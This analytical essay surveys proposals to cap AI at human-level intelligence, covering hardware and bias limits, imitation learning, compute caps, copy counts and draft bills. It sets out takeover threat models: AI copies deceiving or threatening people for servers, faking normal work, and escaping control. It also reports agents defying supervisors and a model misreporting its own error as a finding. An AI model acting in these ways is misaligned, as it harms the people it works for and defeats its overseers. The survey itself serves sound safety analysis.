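# The proposal to cap AI at or below human-level intelligence

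## What the proposal is and the case for it

The proposal to cap artificial intelligence (AI) at or below human level is a common reply to warnings about advanced AI. Most of those warnings concern machines that can outthink people. Such a machine might pursue aims its makers never intended, and people might not notice in time or might be unable to stop it. Proponents of a cap argue that if the danger comes from machines smarter than people, engineers should build them only as smart as people, or slightly less so. Versions of the proposal have appeared in forum threads, research papers and a book-length essay, and by 2026 in bills.

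### A prediction and a policy

In its everyday form, the proposal is a reply to warnings about AI, and it conflates a prediction with a policy. The prediction is that AI will level off at around human ability, or that its builders can easily stop there, so the warnings no longer apply. The policy is that AI ought to stop there, and that designers, companies or governments should make sure it does. Someone who expects AI to pass human level and keep improving will reject the prediction, and may want the policy more for that reason.

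The prediction that AI progress will stop at human level is poorly supported. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for building advanced AI safely, assumes that AI has no "human ceiling" and will keep improving after it matches the most capable person at a task. It assumes this partly because AI has already passed people at several tasks, and partly because it finds no principled argument for a halt at parity. For example, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) point out in *Artificial Stupidity* that Go programs went from strong amateur to weak professional to better than any human within a few months.

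All of this concerns only the prediction that AI will stop at human-level intelligence by itself. Evidence that it won't stop is not an argument against capping it, just as the fact that cars can go much faster than the speed limit is a reason to have a limit, not an objection to one.

*Human-level AI* does about as well as a person on most intellectual tasks, though people dispute which person and which tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. A *superintelligence* would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all such tasks. *Narrow AI* does one kind of thing, such as playing chess, and may do it better than any human. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A trained model is a file, and each running instance of it is a *copy*. Many copies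 can run from the same file at once.

"Human level" is the least well defined of these. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that there is no single level to stop at, because people differ enormously in what they can do and an AI will be far above them at some tasks while below them at others. He still wants a limit at roughly human level, but defines it by other means.

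### Limits in the machine

An early worked-out version of the proposal dates from September 2014, when members of the forum LessWrong began reading *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had compared AI progress to a train that would run through Humanville station, which stands for human-level intelligence, without slowing down. In the comments on the post that opened the discussion, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reader called rlsj asked who really needed AGI. Robots able to work as labourers, clerks and low-level managers, rlsj said, would probably be enough for a society of abundance. Another reader, NxGenSentience, then asked why engineers could not take some obvious measures to stop the train.

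The proposed measures were physical. The machine's mind would run on chips with circuits permanently fixed at the factory, so that it could not rewrite its own code. It would have no wireless links or network sockets. It would have tamper switches and a one-way channel that reported to its keepers and that it could not access, much as a pacemaker can send out data without its wearer's involvement. Its power cell would run down and its keepers would lock up the spares, so that a machine with any drive to keep running would have a reason to behave. The robots would have to communicate much as people do, and their keepers could track them by satellite to see whether they were gathering. They would still be useful because they would not sleep, eat or fall ill. NxGenSentience wanted only a "layover" at Humanville, long enough to learn how such machines go wrong.

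A third reader, leplen, answered that anyone who had reached Humanville would know enough to keep going. The machine would too, because somebody would understand a mind that engineers had built, whereas nobody understands the brains that evolution gave people. NxGenSentience agreed that the machine would have this knowledge but denied that it would be enough, since people can read about their own brain chemistry and still cannot improve it by thinking. A machine on fixed chips would need a chip factory, and its keepers would notice if it tried to get one. leplen replied that it would need only an ordinary computer on which to make a software replica of itself. That seems right, so most of the protection in this design comes from the isolation and rather little from the fixed chips. The design is also dated, since today's leading models are software from the start and people reach them over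 the internet.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to limit the thinking itself. The name "artificial stupidity" comes from chatbots and video games. Alan Turing, who proposed testing a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person, noted in 1950 that the machine would have to get some sums wrong on purpose. Game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want the same kind of handicap as a safety measure: find out what an average human brain can do, then hold the machine at or under it. Between them the 2018 and 2020 papers arrive at these limits:

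| Human limit | Estimate for people | Limit for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | at most about 10¹⁵ bits | about 10⁷ bits; more than 10 Gb counts as unsafe |
| Working memory | seven items, give or take two | two or three pointers to stored items |
| Perception | up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | an artificial delay that depends on the content |
| Choice | time rises in line with the information in the options | the same rule, built in |
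| Calculation | at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second | fewer than a person uses, with restrictions on the program's structure as well |

The storage figure is low because a program might store knowledge far more compactly than a brain does. The danger threshold is 10 Gb because compressed English Wikipedia is roughly that size, and a machine with permanent access to all of it would have an advantage over any person.

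Hardware limits restrict a machine's speed. A machine as slow as a person could still think better than a person, because evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy add software limits. They would either hard-code a rule against the machine rewriting its own code or encrypt that code. They would also log every process and the compute it used, in a record the machine could not erase. Their strangest proposal is to give the machine human biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating what a task will take, would spoil any plan for a takeover. Status quo bias would make inaction attractive. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of a thing, would keep the machine from hacking anything.

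No experiment supports that list of biases, and it is the weakest part of the design. People have all of these biases and have still planned wars and coups. The list includes confirmation bias because it would strengthen the machine's belief that helping humans is useful, but it would strengthen a bad belief just as well. Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that designers should add biases with caution. They also acknowledge that they assume the first AGI will come from neural networks that emulate the parts of the brain, and that a machine under such heavy constraints may not achieve general intelligence at all.

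According to Aguirre, the general models of early 2025 contained up to trillions of numbers. Even at one byte each, a trillion numbers take up a hundred times the storage that Trazzi and Yampolskiy called unsafe. Copying human limits might still be a sound idea, but storage looks like a bad limit to start with.

### Limits from imitation

Another route is to limit what the system learns rather than the hardware it runs on. Imitation learning trains a system to do what a person would do in the same situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from what it gains by being faster and more consistent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people imitated. Both papers treat this limit as a drawback, but it is what makes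 imitation learning attractive to anyone who wants a cap.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, and a system that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell from one.

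Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that something could go wrong inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer long known for his warnings about AI, argues that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain the means of working out how to reach goals. That part of the system, he argues, would discover that the surest way to reach most goals is to take control of people. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people calls for human planning, which is decent, a bit lazy and far from optimal. They add that something would still have to carry out a subroutine's plan, for example by sending emails and moving money, and that Yudkowsky's argument does not show that anything in the imitator would do so. They conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible.

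Their opening step is weak evidence for safety, because nobody has taken control of humanity but nobody has ever been able to. Plenty of people have taken as much power as they could get. A defender can answer that most people lose interest in further wealth long before world domination, and that a faithful imitator would do the same. That is probably true of most people, but a safety argument has to cover the others too. The imitator would therefore be safe mainly because it is no stronger than a person, with its human motives adding some less certain protection. Many other designs could be safe for the same reason, but only while they stayed weak.

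Training an AI to imitate people probably would not keep it at or below human level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers bounding AI by imitation and rejects it, because developers train a model on almost everything people have written, rather than on one person. The model could therefore plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has, even without advantages in speed or number of copies. The leading models are also no longer pure imitators. Aguirre describes how developers first train a model to predict text, then raise its abilities with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. This moves such models towards the class that Cohen and Hutter themselves regard as dangerous.

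### Limits by law

Aguirre's own proposal is the most complete of the four, and it does not depend on any one design. Its closing chapter, *The choice before us*, proposes hard global limits that hold AI's general capability to "approximately human level", while computers continue to process data in ways people cannot and do the chores nobody wants.

Aguirre distrusts the phrase, so he sorts AI into grades. Human-competitive AI performs a broad range of tasks about as well as an ordinary person, and expert-competitive AI performs most tasks as well as an expert. The next grade, which he calls full AGI, does essentially everything at or above the level of top experts, without supervision, and no single human could match it. Superintelligence is the highest grade. He would prohibit full AGI and superintelligence and regulate systems that come close to them. His limit is therefore at the top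 of human ability, well above the average person, the standard Trazzi and Yampolskiy use. In March 2025 he graded the best models as human-competitive and thought one of them might be at expert level in mathematics and programming. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they are now closer to his limit.

Aguirre most wants to prevent AI that combines three properties: autonomy (acting without much direction), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is superb at only one game. A system that only answers questions may be general and very capable but does not act on its own. He says that only humans so far have all three properties to a high degree, and that a machine that had them could replace people outright.

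He proposes four measures. Developers would count and report the compute they use. Governments would put hard caps on the compute that goes into a model and on the rate at which it runs. Anyone who built or operated a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for the harm it did even if no one could prove fault. A developer could avoid this by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Licensing would require more evidence of safety as capability rose, up to guarantees before development began.

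The compute caps are meant to rule out superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that they are too blunt to prevent AGI unless governments set them quite low, because compute is only a proxy for capability and capability is only a proxy for risk. To prevent AGI, he relies on liability and licensing to make companies choose to build something else. He also admits that the three properties are hard to separate, because increasing one a lot tends to increase the others, and a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

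Under these rules companies could go on building what he calls Tool AI. Narrow systems could exceed human ability by any margin. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so a cap aimed at the largest general models would not affect it. General systems at human level would also be allowed, and engineers could combine components into a more powerful system, provided that people could follow what the parts were doing.

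### What a stop would buy

Supporters of a cap have two reasons for thinking human-level AI is safer than superhuman AI, and they often blur them. The first is that people can still check its work. Given enough time, a person can follow what a human-level system has done, and many methods of training an AI to behave well depend on someone being able to judge its output. The second is that a human-level system that misbehaves anyway has only a person's abilities. The first reason seems stronger because it gives people a way to correct the system, while the second depends only on people being able to defeat it.

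*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that there is no ceiling on AI capability and expects that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that goes into AI safety. Its plan therefore depends on methods that let people oversee systems more capable than themselves. A cap that held would postpone the need for those methods.

NxGenSentience wanted to use this time to watch early machines under guard. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that imitators might serve as research assistants and speed up work on safety, though it doubts that they can compete with other systems in the long run.

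Aguirre thinks people would give up surprisingly few of AI's benefits. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth even if nothing bigger were ever trained. Aguirre accepts that some cures would arrive later and calls that a real drawback. But he argues that almost everyone will still get the rewards if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, whereas it may lose everything if it rushes. "Almost everyone" excludes the people who would die waiting for those cures, and a longer wait would mean more such deaths.

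Aguirre would allow AI to exceed human level one day, once humanity understands the technology well and after a discussion that isn't limited to a few companies. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who propose artificial stupidity, say that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from their design, so anyone who wanted to go beyond human level would have to start again with a different design.

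## Why AI at human level might still be dangerous

Some critics of the proposal argue that AI won't stay at human level because nothing would hold it there. Others argue that human-level AI would already be dangerous because developers could run many copies of it at high speed. Only the second argument counts against a cap.

### No natural ceiling

Evolution built the human brain under constraints that have little to do with thinking. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement by a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives the birth canal as an example. The canal can widen only so much before walking upright becomes difficult, which limited how large human brains could grow. An engineer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Transistors switch at least ten million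 times faster than neurons fire, and a computer's working memory and storage can be far larger than a brain's. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, adds that humans are only the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the best one.

The comparison between computers and brains establishes that machines escape several of the limits on brains, though fast switches alone do not make a machine a good thinker, as pocket calculators show. MIRI grants that computers are much less energy efficient than brains, which makes ability expensive but does not limit it.

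As evidence, MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. In three days, it went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any person.

Three days is the length of one training run, though, and people had been writing Go programs since 1968. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures how long a whole field took. It dates the first beginner-level machine to 1957, on rather thin sources, and the first machine rated above the best human to 2006, 49 years later. Companion studies give more than 30 years for Go and about 38 for English draughts. Image classification took only three years to go from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that general AI would probably cross the human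 range slowly too. If it combines many narrow skills, and each moves slowly through the human range at a different time, its overall ability is unlikely to jump.

The slow and fast figures are compatible, because researchers spent the decades finding a method and the three days applying it. Governments would have plenty of time to write a law if AI took decades to pass through the human range, but hardly any time to notice if a training run did it in three days.

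Even in games where AI moved slowly through the range of human ability, it kept improving after it passed the best players. By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, against 2882 for the highest-rated human in history, and AI Impacts knew of no upper bound. Draughts programs reached perfect play in 2007, thirteen years after they had overtaken people, and could improve no further.

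Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than game programs did. Doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60 points of Elo, the usual rating scale. Grace roughly calculated that doubling a brain's size would be a change of about seven standard deviations. Since size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, this would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations, which might be worth 300 Elo points. So if machines came to think as people do, extra hardware might help them far more than it helped chess programs. Grace called the correlations problematic, and small differences in brain size between living people are a poor guide to the effect of doubling a brain.

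A better reason to expect AI progress to slow near human level is that humans are doing the research. People can spot and correct the mistakes of a mind weaker than their own, but this may get harder as the mind approaches theirs. Chess is evidence against this, since programmers who could never have beaten the world champion wrote programs that did. But a chess game has a clear winner, so the programmers didn't need to be good judges of play, and much of science and politics has no such clear measure of success. The argument also weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because the researchers then become more capable too.

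The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of AI quickly improving itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. A summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum cites chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. If that holds for intelligence in general, AI would still move beyond human level, but perhaps slowly.

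AI now forecasts about as well as human professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points per question, and they were further behind at the end than at the start. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap then shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is indistinguishable from luck (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion using a separate test.

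The forecasting bots went from clearly worse than experts to about equal within roughly a year. Two seasons are too few to show whether they will level off there. Staying about equal to experts for several years would be decent evidence of a plateau at human level, at least in forecasting, but the history of games suggests that this won't happen.

All this makes it very likely that AI will pass human level if developers keep trying to improve it. A deliberate stop is still possible, but if going further takes little more than extra GPUs, someone would have to enforce the cap for as long as it was meant to last.

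### Hundreds of millions of copies

A cap that held would still allow AI that thinks as well as a capable person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that such AI could defeat humanity. His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes vastly more compute than running it, so whoever has enough compute to train a human-level model can also run a great many copies.

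Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person working remotely can do. He assumed it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips.

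Karnofsky compares copies of a human-level AI to an enormous population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Humans could switch off the servers the copies run on, so the copies would need servers that nobody would switch off. He suggests that they might persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or pretend to do their normal work while using a company's servers for something else. He expects that they would mostly behave well until they could act together, as people often do before a revolution.

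He assumes that the copies want to do this and can coordinate. His argument concerns only their ability, so a reader who trusts human-level AI to follow instructions can accept every step without alarm. That trust may be misplaced, since large groups of agents have already acted together against their supervisors' instructions, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (September 2026). Obedient copies would be dangerous in a different way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that a dictator or a rogue company could use a population of AIs to seize power, and obedience would help them do so.

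The figure of 300 million depends on Karnofsky's guess about how much compute training would take. If training took a thousandth as much compute and running the AI took the same amount, the figure would be 300,000. Estimates based on actual hardware avoid that guess but rely on others.

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could deploy on tasks that AI could already do. It estimated that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But OpenAI's model GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods and estimated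 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new AI chips could run, based on projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States, by comparison, has about 100 million knowledge workers. On a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

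These estimates measure different things, so they don't show growth from 7 million to 700 million in a year. Epoch's 2025 figure covers one company's hardware and tries to measure work done. Li and Bye cover the whole industry and count only hours, noting that the quality of the work varies. Today's agents also can't do everything a person can. Even so, the hardware for a very large population of human-level AI would already exist when the first such model appeared.

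### Speed

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He is describing an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which a cap would forbid. But his estimates of speed and the number of copies could still apply to a model that a cap allowed.

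If a company ran only 1,000 copies of a human-level model at ten times human speed, the bottom of his range, they would do the work of 42,000 full-time employees. Copies don't sleep, so each would work 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40. At ten times human speed, that equals 1,680 hours of human work, or the weekly work of 42 employees.

| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Full-time workers they equal |
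|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1× | 42 |
| 1,000 | 1× | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 10× | 42,000 |
| 1,000 | 100× | 420,000 |

Suppose 1,000 copies of a human-level AI each work ten times as fast as a person. A supervisor who leaves at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday is away for 64 hours, in which each copy does 640 hours of work, or sixteen working weeks. This weakens the better of the two reasons for thinking human-level AI safe, which is that people can check what it does. Given time, a person could follow anything one copy had done, but checking everything from all 1,000 would take thousands of people, even if checking were much quicker than doing the work. Spot checks would probably catch a fault that every copy had, but they would be much less likely to catch something that one copy did once.

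The possibility of running many copies of an AI also weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument that AIs that imitate people would be safe because no human has ever taken control of humanity. No human has been able to make 1,000 copies of themselves and put them all to work on taking control, and organised groups of people have taken control of whole countries.

### What might hold the copies back

Much work has to wait for the physical world. Cells in a dish don't grow faster when the biologist thinks faster, and Amodei acknowledges that the world's response time may limit even his country of geniuses. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster, and even unlimited thinking speed could only double the project's speed. New medicines also have to go through trials and regulatory review. The figure of 42,000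 therefore overstates what the copies would do for laboratory science, perhaps by a lot. It is a better guide to programming and hacking, where a computer usually responds quickly. Persuasion is somewhere in between, because people read at their own pace but a thousand copies can write to many people at once.

Compute is scarce too, and running copies faster leaves less of it for running more copies. According to AISafety.info, doing a computation in a millionth of the time takes a million times as much computing power. Li and Bye's 171 million agents therefore can't simply be multiplied by Amodei's hundredfold speed. But the example needs only 1,000 copies, about 0.003 percent of Li and Bye's lower count. Even if each copy needed ten times the compute of an ordinary agent, together they would use only about 0.03 percent of the compute needed to run that lower count.

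Supply is also growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li attributes only part of that growth to extra compute, which grew 2.6 times. According to Epoch's overview of its research, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A cap on ability would not by itself stop prices from falling. If they kept falling at that rate for two years, the same money would buy about 170 times as many copies of an AI no smarter than before.

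Another objection is that 1,000 copies are worth less than 1,000 people. People bring different educations and different blind spots, whereas copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Trammell (2026) similarly argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may do the same work, and that a second paper describing the same idea is worth almost nothing. In the forecasting results, a team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored about 12 points per question worse than the professionals, while the ten best bots nearly matched them. Many of the 274 were presumably weak, so this is some evidence that quantity doesn't make up for quality. But they were different bots, so it isn't evidence about copies of one good model.

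Shared mistakes among copies of an AI do little to make them safer. When one employee in a company of 1,000 is dishonest, the others can usually report it. If every copy has the same fault, there may be no copy that would report it, and a copy assigned to check another's work may approve the fault. Duplicated effort also matters less to an attacker than to a scientist. An attacker can make a thousand nearly identical attempts to break into different computers and may need only one to succeed.

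Defenders of a cap can answer more directly by proposing to limit the machines' speed and number as well as their ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy already restrict how many calculations their machine does per second, and Aguirre would limit the rate at which a model runs. Ten copies at human speed do the work of 42 people, and 42 remote workers seem unlikely to overthrow civilisation. This seems to be a good answer to the arithmetic, but it means giving up the simple version of the proposal, in which keeping each machine no smarter than a person is enough.

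Karnofsky considers a world that limits human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. He describes it in the researcher Carl Shulman's words as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single copy of the AI could break into some of the remaining computers, copy itself, recruit a few people and earn money to rent more computers. From outside, this might look like a small trading firm renting servers.

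A copy of a human-level AI would have to overcome several obstacles to escape and keep running. It would have to take its own model file with it, find enough suitable chips and keep the computing bill from being noticed. It would also have to get past the people defending those computers, who would be as capable as it is and may have AI copies of their own to help. Limiting the number of copies would still reduce the danger, because fewer copies would mean fewer chances to escape. To deal with a copy that did escape, the limit would have to cover every large collection of chips that could run it, including those whose owners had never built an AI.

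## Where the line would be drawn and how it would be measured

A cap needs a measurable threshold, and "human level" is an odd one if taken literally. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that invites the public to try its new human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. Its makers explain that most people can't do these things either. Nobody would build such a machine, since any computer can do the multiplication and engineers would have to deliberately prevent it.

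An AI that is as good as people at what people do well will be much better than them at other things. A law has to specify which skills count and how to combine them, and that choice can determine whether a machine is legal. Suppose a regulator tests ten skills on which an ordinary person scores 100, and a machine scores 300 on five of them and 40 on the other five. Its average is 170, far above the human level. But if the law bans only machines that match people at all ten skills, this one is legal, and its maker can keep it legal by leaving one weakness unfixed. Yampolskiy thinks that AI was already smarter than any human in 2021 if one averages over all possible problems, including those people never think about.

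### How uneven current models are

The leading models of 2026 are very good at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to the company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

AI has done much worse at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

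*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure in an earlier round of the same test. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A competent research assistant would probably have noticed the mistake. But Epoch removed a chart-making task from the test because a model could now do it acceptably most of the time. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, a score of zero tasks passed is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems.

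Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, calls this mixture of strengths and gaps "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that equals most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and he writes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. It turned a small USB keyboard into a games console on the first attempt, with no public instructions to follow. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by W. H. Auden, its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game. Mollick had to point out each fault, which the model could then fix in minutes.

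### A line at matching people

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines the term much more broadly than most writers do. The definition covers any AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Most people would call that human-level AI. But a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Sanders's own post, according to Axios, described a mind "smarter than any human".

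The three wordings draw different lines. An AI as good as an average adult would be illegal under the summary but legal under the other two. An AI slightly better than the average adult might be illegal under the office's statement but legal under the post. The difference matters because, under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty".

Existing models might already fall under the summary's wording. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test of how well an AI explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of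 the test's levels. Both statements could be used to argue that the wording covers Astra, but Epoch's results could be used to argue the opposite, because the model got 65% of the marks there and its work would have been sent back.

Astra and Fable 5.2 are probably over the line if "human" means an ordinary adult doing tasks at a computer, but probably not if it means a professional doing a whole job. Sanders and Casar also propose a pause on advanced AI development until a new agency has rules in place, which suggests that they don't regard today's models as banned. They don't state this in their summary, though, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The clause about easy modification makes the line even harder to find. A model that forgets everything between sessions is worse than a person at most jobs, but giving it a file of notes may be enough to fix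 that.

A legislature could define human-level intelligence with a test. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* reports that Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and many others have proposed a framework for measuring how far current AI is from AGI. It would at least give everyone the same definition. But Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers often calibrate their tests against earlier AI rather than against people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. All this tends to make AI look better than it is. Under a cap, however, a company whose model was close to the limit would want it to score badly, and making a model fail a test is easier than making it pass.

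The position of a line on a benchmark scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 4,605 benchmark scores into a single measure of capability to study AI prices. When Zhu left out benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Its agreement with the original ranking was 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The distances between models changed enough to move the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the main estimate of 0.73. A regulator can probably rely on such a scale to tell which of two models is better, but telling whether a model has reached a fixed score also requires reliable distances.

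That is an argument for dropping the comparison with people and forbidding anything more capable than the best model on a given date. This would work well if capability were one quantity, but models can rank differently on different skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale but 164 on its software scale, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 167. A new model that beat Fable at mathematics and lost to it at programming would be more or less capable depending on which skill was measured.

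### A line at dangerous abilities

People worry about human-level AI because of particular things it might do, such as taking over AI research, breaking into computer networks or getting round its supervisors. Human level is a stand-in for those abilities, and it becomes a worse one as AI gets closer to them, because each may arrive at a different time. Some could arrive well before a machine matched people at everything. Chess programs beat the world champion while still judging positions less well than a grandmaster, because they could search so many more moves. Go programs that could beat any professional won for years without a skill that looked essential, and the gap left a blind spot that a good amateur could exploit.

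An AI's weakness is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the missing skill and the AI has no other way to do the task. An AI that is bad at choosing research questions might make up for it by trying thousands of them. Yampolskiy argues that AI needs to surpass people in only a few strategic domains to be dangerous. He lists things narrow AI could already do in 2021 that no person can, including working out passwords from the sound of typing. A law against matching people across a broad range of tasks would not cover these narrow systems.

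The campaign group ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would restrict AI that could seriously damage national security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Alongside their parity test, Sanders and Casar have a similar clause covering AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

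The British definition is closer to what the bills' supporters fear, and it deals better with copies. A thousand copies of a model may be able to overwhelm a police force or a regulator when one could not. The model would still pass a parity test, because the test is run on a single copy, but the British definition would apply if the copies counted as one system.

The only conclusive proof that an AI can neutralise the authorities is that it does so. Testers therefore have to look at component skills, such as finding security holes or resisting shutdown, and judge what the AI could do with them combined. The British bill would accordingly monitor and restrict precursors as well. Many of the component skills have good uses. A model that finds security holes can help someone defend a network, but it can also help an attacker. If a model doesn't show an ability in a test, that is only weak evidence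 that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the prompt or the tools that would have brought it out.

Testers also can't examine a model until a developer has trained it. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* calls it dangerous to develop systems first and decide afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe. By then the company has spent a lot of money and will want to use the model, and others may want to steal it.

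### A line in compute

A regulator can count compute before a training run begins. Aguirre would initially cap the total compute that goes into any output of a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate at which the model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their figures once they reached 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Chips could meter their own use and produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and compute behind a model.

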